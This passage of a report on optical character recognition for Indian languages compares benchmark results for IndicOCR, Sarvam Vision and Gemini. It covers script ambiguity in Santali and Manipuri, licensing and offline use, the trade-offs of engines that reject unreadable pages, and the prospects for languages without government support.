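| Hindi | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Tamil | 91.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| Maithili | 83.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 51.0 |
| Odia | 75.7 | 77.5 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 75.4 |
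| Manipuri | 83.8 | 81.9 | 0.8 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| Santali | 74.7 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 80.3 | 64.0 |
| Kashmiri | 52.2 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 55.9 | 44.5 |

On Sarvam's benchmark, Sarvam Vision beat Gemini in all 22 Indian languages. On Bodhan's benchmark, Gemini beat Sarvam Vision in 13 languages, tied in three and lost in six. The second test used a slightly newer Gemini model, which may explain part of the reversal, but companies also tend to collect test pages that resemble their training pages. IndicOCR's makers published overall scores that put a rival first (86.6 for Sarvam Vision, 86.2 for IndicOCR and 80.4 for Gemini), which makes their figures more credible.

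Gemini's scores for Santali and Manipuri can be reconciled only if the two benchmarks used different scripts. People write Santali in Ol Chiki, Devanagari, Bengali or Odia letters, and Manipuri in Meetei Mayek or Bengali letters. Neither benchmark's maker says which script it tested. Google's Cloud Vision lists neither language as supported, but it supports Bengali letters and scored 83% for Manipuri on Sarvam's benchmark, so those pages were very probably in Bengali letters. Bodhan's pages were probably in Ol Chiki and Meetei Mayek. The scores of about zero on those pages fit the results of Kargaran and colleagues, in which the models never produced Ol Chiki and never read a Meetei Mayek sentence accurately.

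If so, the Santali results are the best evidence that building for a language works. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.5 points lower in Santali than in English, while IndicOCR scored 22.3 points lower. IndicOCR, with 0.8 billion parameters, could read Santali when one of the strongest general models could not, presumably because its developers had trained it on the script.

For most of the other languages, a purpose-built engine adds little for someone who can already use Gemini. IndicOCR beat Gemini on print in only five of the 22 languages: Santali, Manipuri, Kashmiri, Sindhi and Konkani. Without Santali and Manipuri, the averages would be 88.0 for Gemini, 87.5 for Sarvam Vision and 86.6 for IndicOCR. Other general models scored much lower than Gemini. Google's downloadable Gemma-4-31B, for example, scored 38.7 in Odia.

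A large gap also remains in some languages that developers did build for. IndicOCR misreads one Santali word in four and almost half of the Kashmiri words. At the Santali error rate, a search for a two-word name that appears once would succeed only about 56% of the time, if errors are independent. If the Kashmiri pages were in the language's usual Arabic-based script, the sloping Nastaliq style cannot fully explain the errors, because Urdu is usually written in the same style and IndicOCR scored 85.9 on it.

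Handwriting recognition is further behind. IndicOCR reads handwriting in 12 Indian languages, which leaves out Santali, Kashmiri and eight other scheduled languages. Gemini led with an average of 72.0 across those 12 languages and English, ahead of IndicOCR with 66.7 and Sarvam Vision with 55.4. Sarvam's engine was the most accurate in *DohaScript*, an independent test, but the test covered only six Hindi couplets.

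Sarvam says version 2.1 reads handwriting in 11 Indian languages. According to Amar Ujala's *टेढ़े-मेढ़े स्कैन भी समझेगा एआई* (2026), a Hindi news report on the launch, it reached 87.39% word accuracy on Sarvam's new benchmark of 6,909 samples. The first version's scores on Sarvam's old benchmark average 87.36%. The two benchmarks use different pages, so comparing these scores cannot show whether accuracy improved.

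### Cost, licences and working offline

An accurate engine helps only people who have access to it. *IndicPage OCR* lists cost, privacy, licensing and the need to work offline as reasons universities, governments and archives may be unable to rely on a company's online service. The new Indian engines differ on all of these. The table also includes Patram 1.5, a document model released in November 2026 by BharatGen, a government-backed consortium led by IIT Bombay.

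| Engine | Terms | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| IndicOCR | free download, with conditions | the user's own computer, or Bodhan's online service |
| Sarvam Vision 2.1 | online service | Sarvam's computers |
| Patram 1.5 | free download, Apache 2.0 licence | the user's own computer |

Sarvam AI's *Document AI* advertises a free tier that requires no credit card. In its sample code, the developer specifies the document's language in advance, which would be awkward for a library with manuscripts in unidentified languages.

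The Apache licence lets anyone modify Patram and use it commercially. IndicOCR's licence is stricter. People can run, change and share the model for free, but a company normally needs written permission to offer it to others as an online service. A product with more than 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement, so Apple would need one to add IndicOCR to the iPhone. The licence also forbids automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights without human oversight, so a bank or land office that used IndicOCR to accept or reject applications would have to keep a person in the process.

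Bodhan AI plans the widest distribution. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) reports that Bodhan AI released IndicOCR as a "digital public good" along with speech and translation models. Educational apps built on them will be free for learners, teachers and partner state governments, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026). These apps could help students like Taiba Khatun in Kolkata. But none of these organisations reports how many people use its engine.

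An engine that works offline may still not work on a cheap phone. IndicOCR's files take up about 1.8 gigabytes, and its installer is set up for an NVIDIA graphics card. Its makers measured a speed of about five to six pages a second on an H100, an expensive data-centre card. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list running HindiOCR-VLM on phones as future work. For now, schools, libraries and offices can run these engines themselves, while most individuals will need an app and an internet connection.

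### Engines that decline to guess

A developer who cannot support a script could at least stop the engine from inventing text. Patram 1.5 partly does this. Faisal (2026) reports in *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* that it flags blank, smudged or illegible form fields instead of filling them in. BharatGen had not published its technical report by late November, so it is unclear how often Patram flags the right fields. An unsupported script is also a different problem from a smudge, because a page in Ol Chiki can be sharp and well lit, and the engine still has to detect that it cannot read the letters.

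One way to do this is to identify the script before reading the text. VL2G's *IndicPhotoOCR*, a toolkit for text in photographs, has a component that assigns each word to one of 12 classes. An ordinary classifier always picks one of its classes, so it would put an Ol Chiki word in whichever class looked most similar. To reject the word instead, it needs a "none of these" class, trained on examples of many other scripts. Developers could test such a component, though not train it, on the images that Kargaran and colleagues made.

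Any such check will also reject some pages that the engine could have read. Suppose a library scans 10,000 pages, of which 200 are in a script its engine does not know. The check catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 2% of the others:

unreadable pages rejected = 200 × 0.95 = 190

readable pages rejected = 9,800 × 0.02 = 196

Half of the rejected pages are readable, and ten pages of invented text still get through. The trade-off is worthwhile for the library, because a librarian can look through 386 pages but would never find 200 bad ones among 10,000. Someone with a single letter to read may be worse off, because a mistaken rejection leaves them with no text at all.

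A strict rule for refusing pages would hurt some users badly. If engines refused every page where they estimated that more than a tenth of the words would be wrong, they would refuse most handwriting in all 12 Indian languages on Bodhan's benchmark, where the best average in any of them was 83%. Refusing every language that is not on the maker's list would be worse. It would have stopped the researchers who used Google's Hindi engine to read Braj, Bhojpuri, Awadhi and Magahi.

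A script check would have let those pages through, because all four languages use Devanagari. But it would also miss confusions between languages that share a script, such as Kazakh and Persian.

Developers could avoid part of the loss by returning doubtful text with a warning. A sighted user could then compare the text with the page. A screen reader could announce "text in a script this app cannot read", so a blind listener would know that the page is not blank and that another app or person might help. This warning would help most where the engine now fails completely, and there it would replace only invented text.

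### Languages without a government programme

India has several advantages that other places may lack. Its government funds research through Bhashini and supports BharatGen, and several of its universities have worked on OCR for decades. Sarvam expects businesses to pay for the results. The Week's *New multi-lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026) describes the Bodhan models as part of planned public infrastructure for education, so schools give the developers a reason to maintain them.

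The choice of languages suggests how much this official backing matters. IndicOCR and Sarvam Vision both cover English and exactly the 22 languages scheduled in India's constitution. These include Sanskrit, which has few speakers, and Dogri, but not Bhojpuri, which has many more speakers than Dogri. The makers evidently chose languages by constitutional status rather than by number of readers. Bhojpuri readers can still try the Hindi engine, but people whose unscheduled language has its own script don't have that option.

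Much of the method could work for other languages. Sarkar and colleagues trained their engines on one GTX 1080 Ti, an old gaming graphics card, and Iqbal and colleagues' Kashmiri engine needed similarly modest equipment. Sarkar and colleagues also needed only a few dozen typed pages for each language that shares a script with Hindi. A team working on a language written in Cyrillic or Arabic letters could start from a Russian or Arabic engine in the same way.

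N'Ko and Adlam, the West African scripts that no model in the test of 158 scripts could produce, are harder cases. Developers cannot borrow from an engine for a widely supported language, and readers of each script are spread over several countries, so no single government has an obvious duty to pay. A developer with a font and some digital text could repeat the Santali experiment by training an engine on artificial images. Someone would then have to scan real pages, pay fluent readers to type them out, and keep the engine working in an app that people have. Public money covered much of that work in India.
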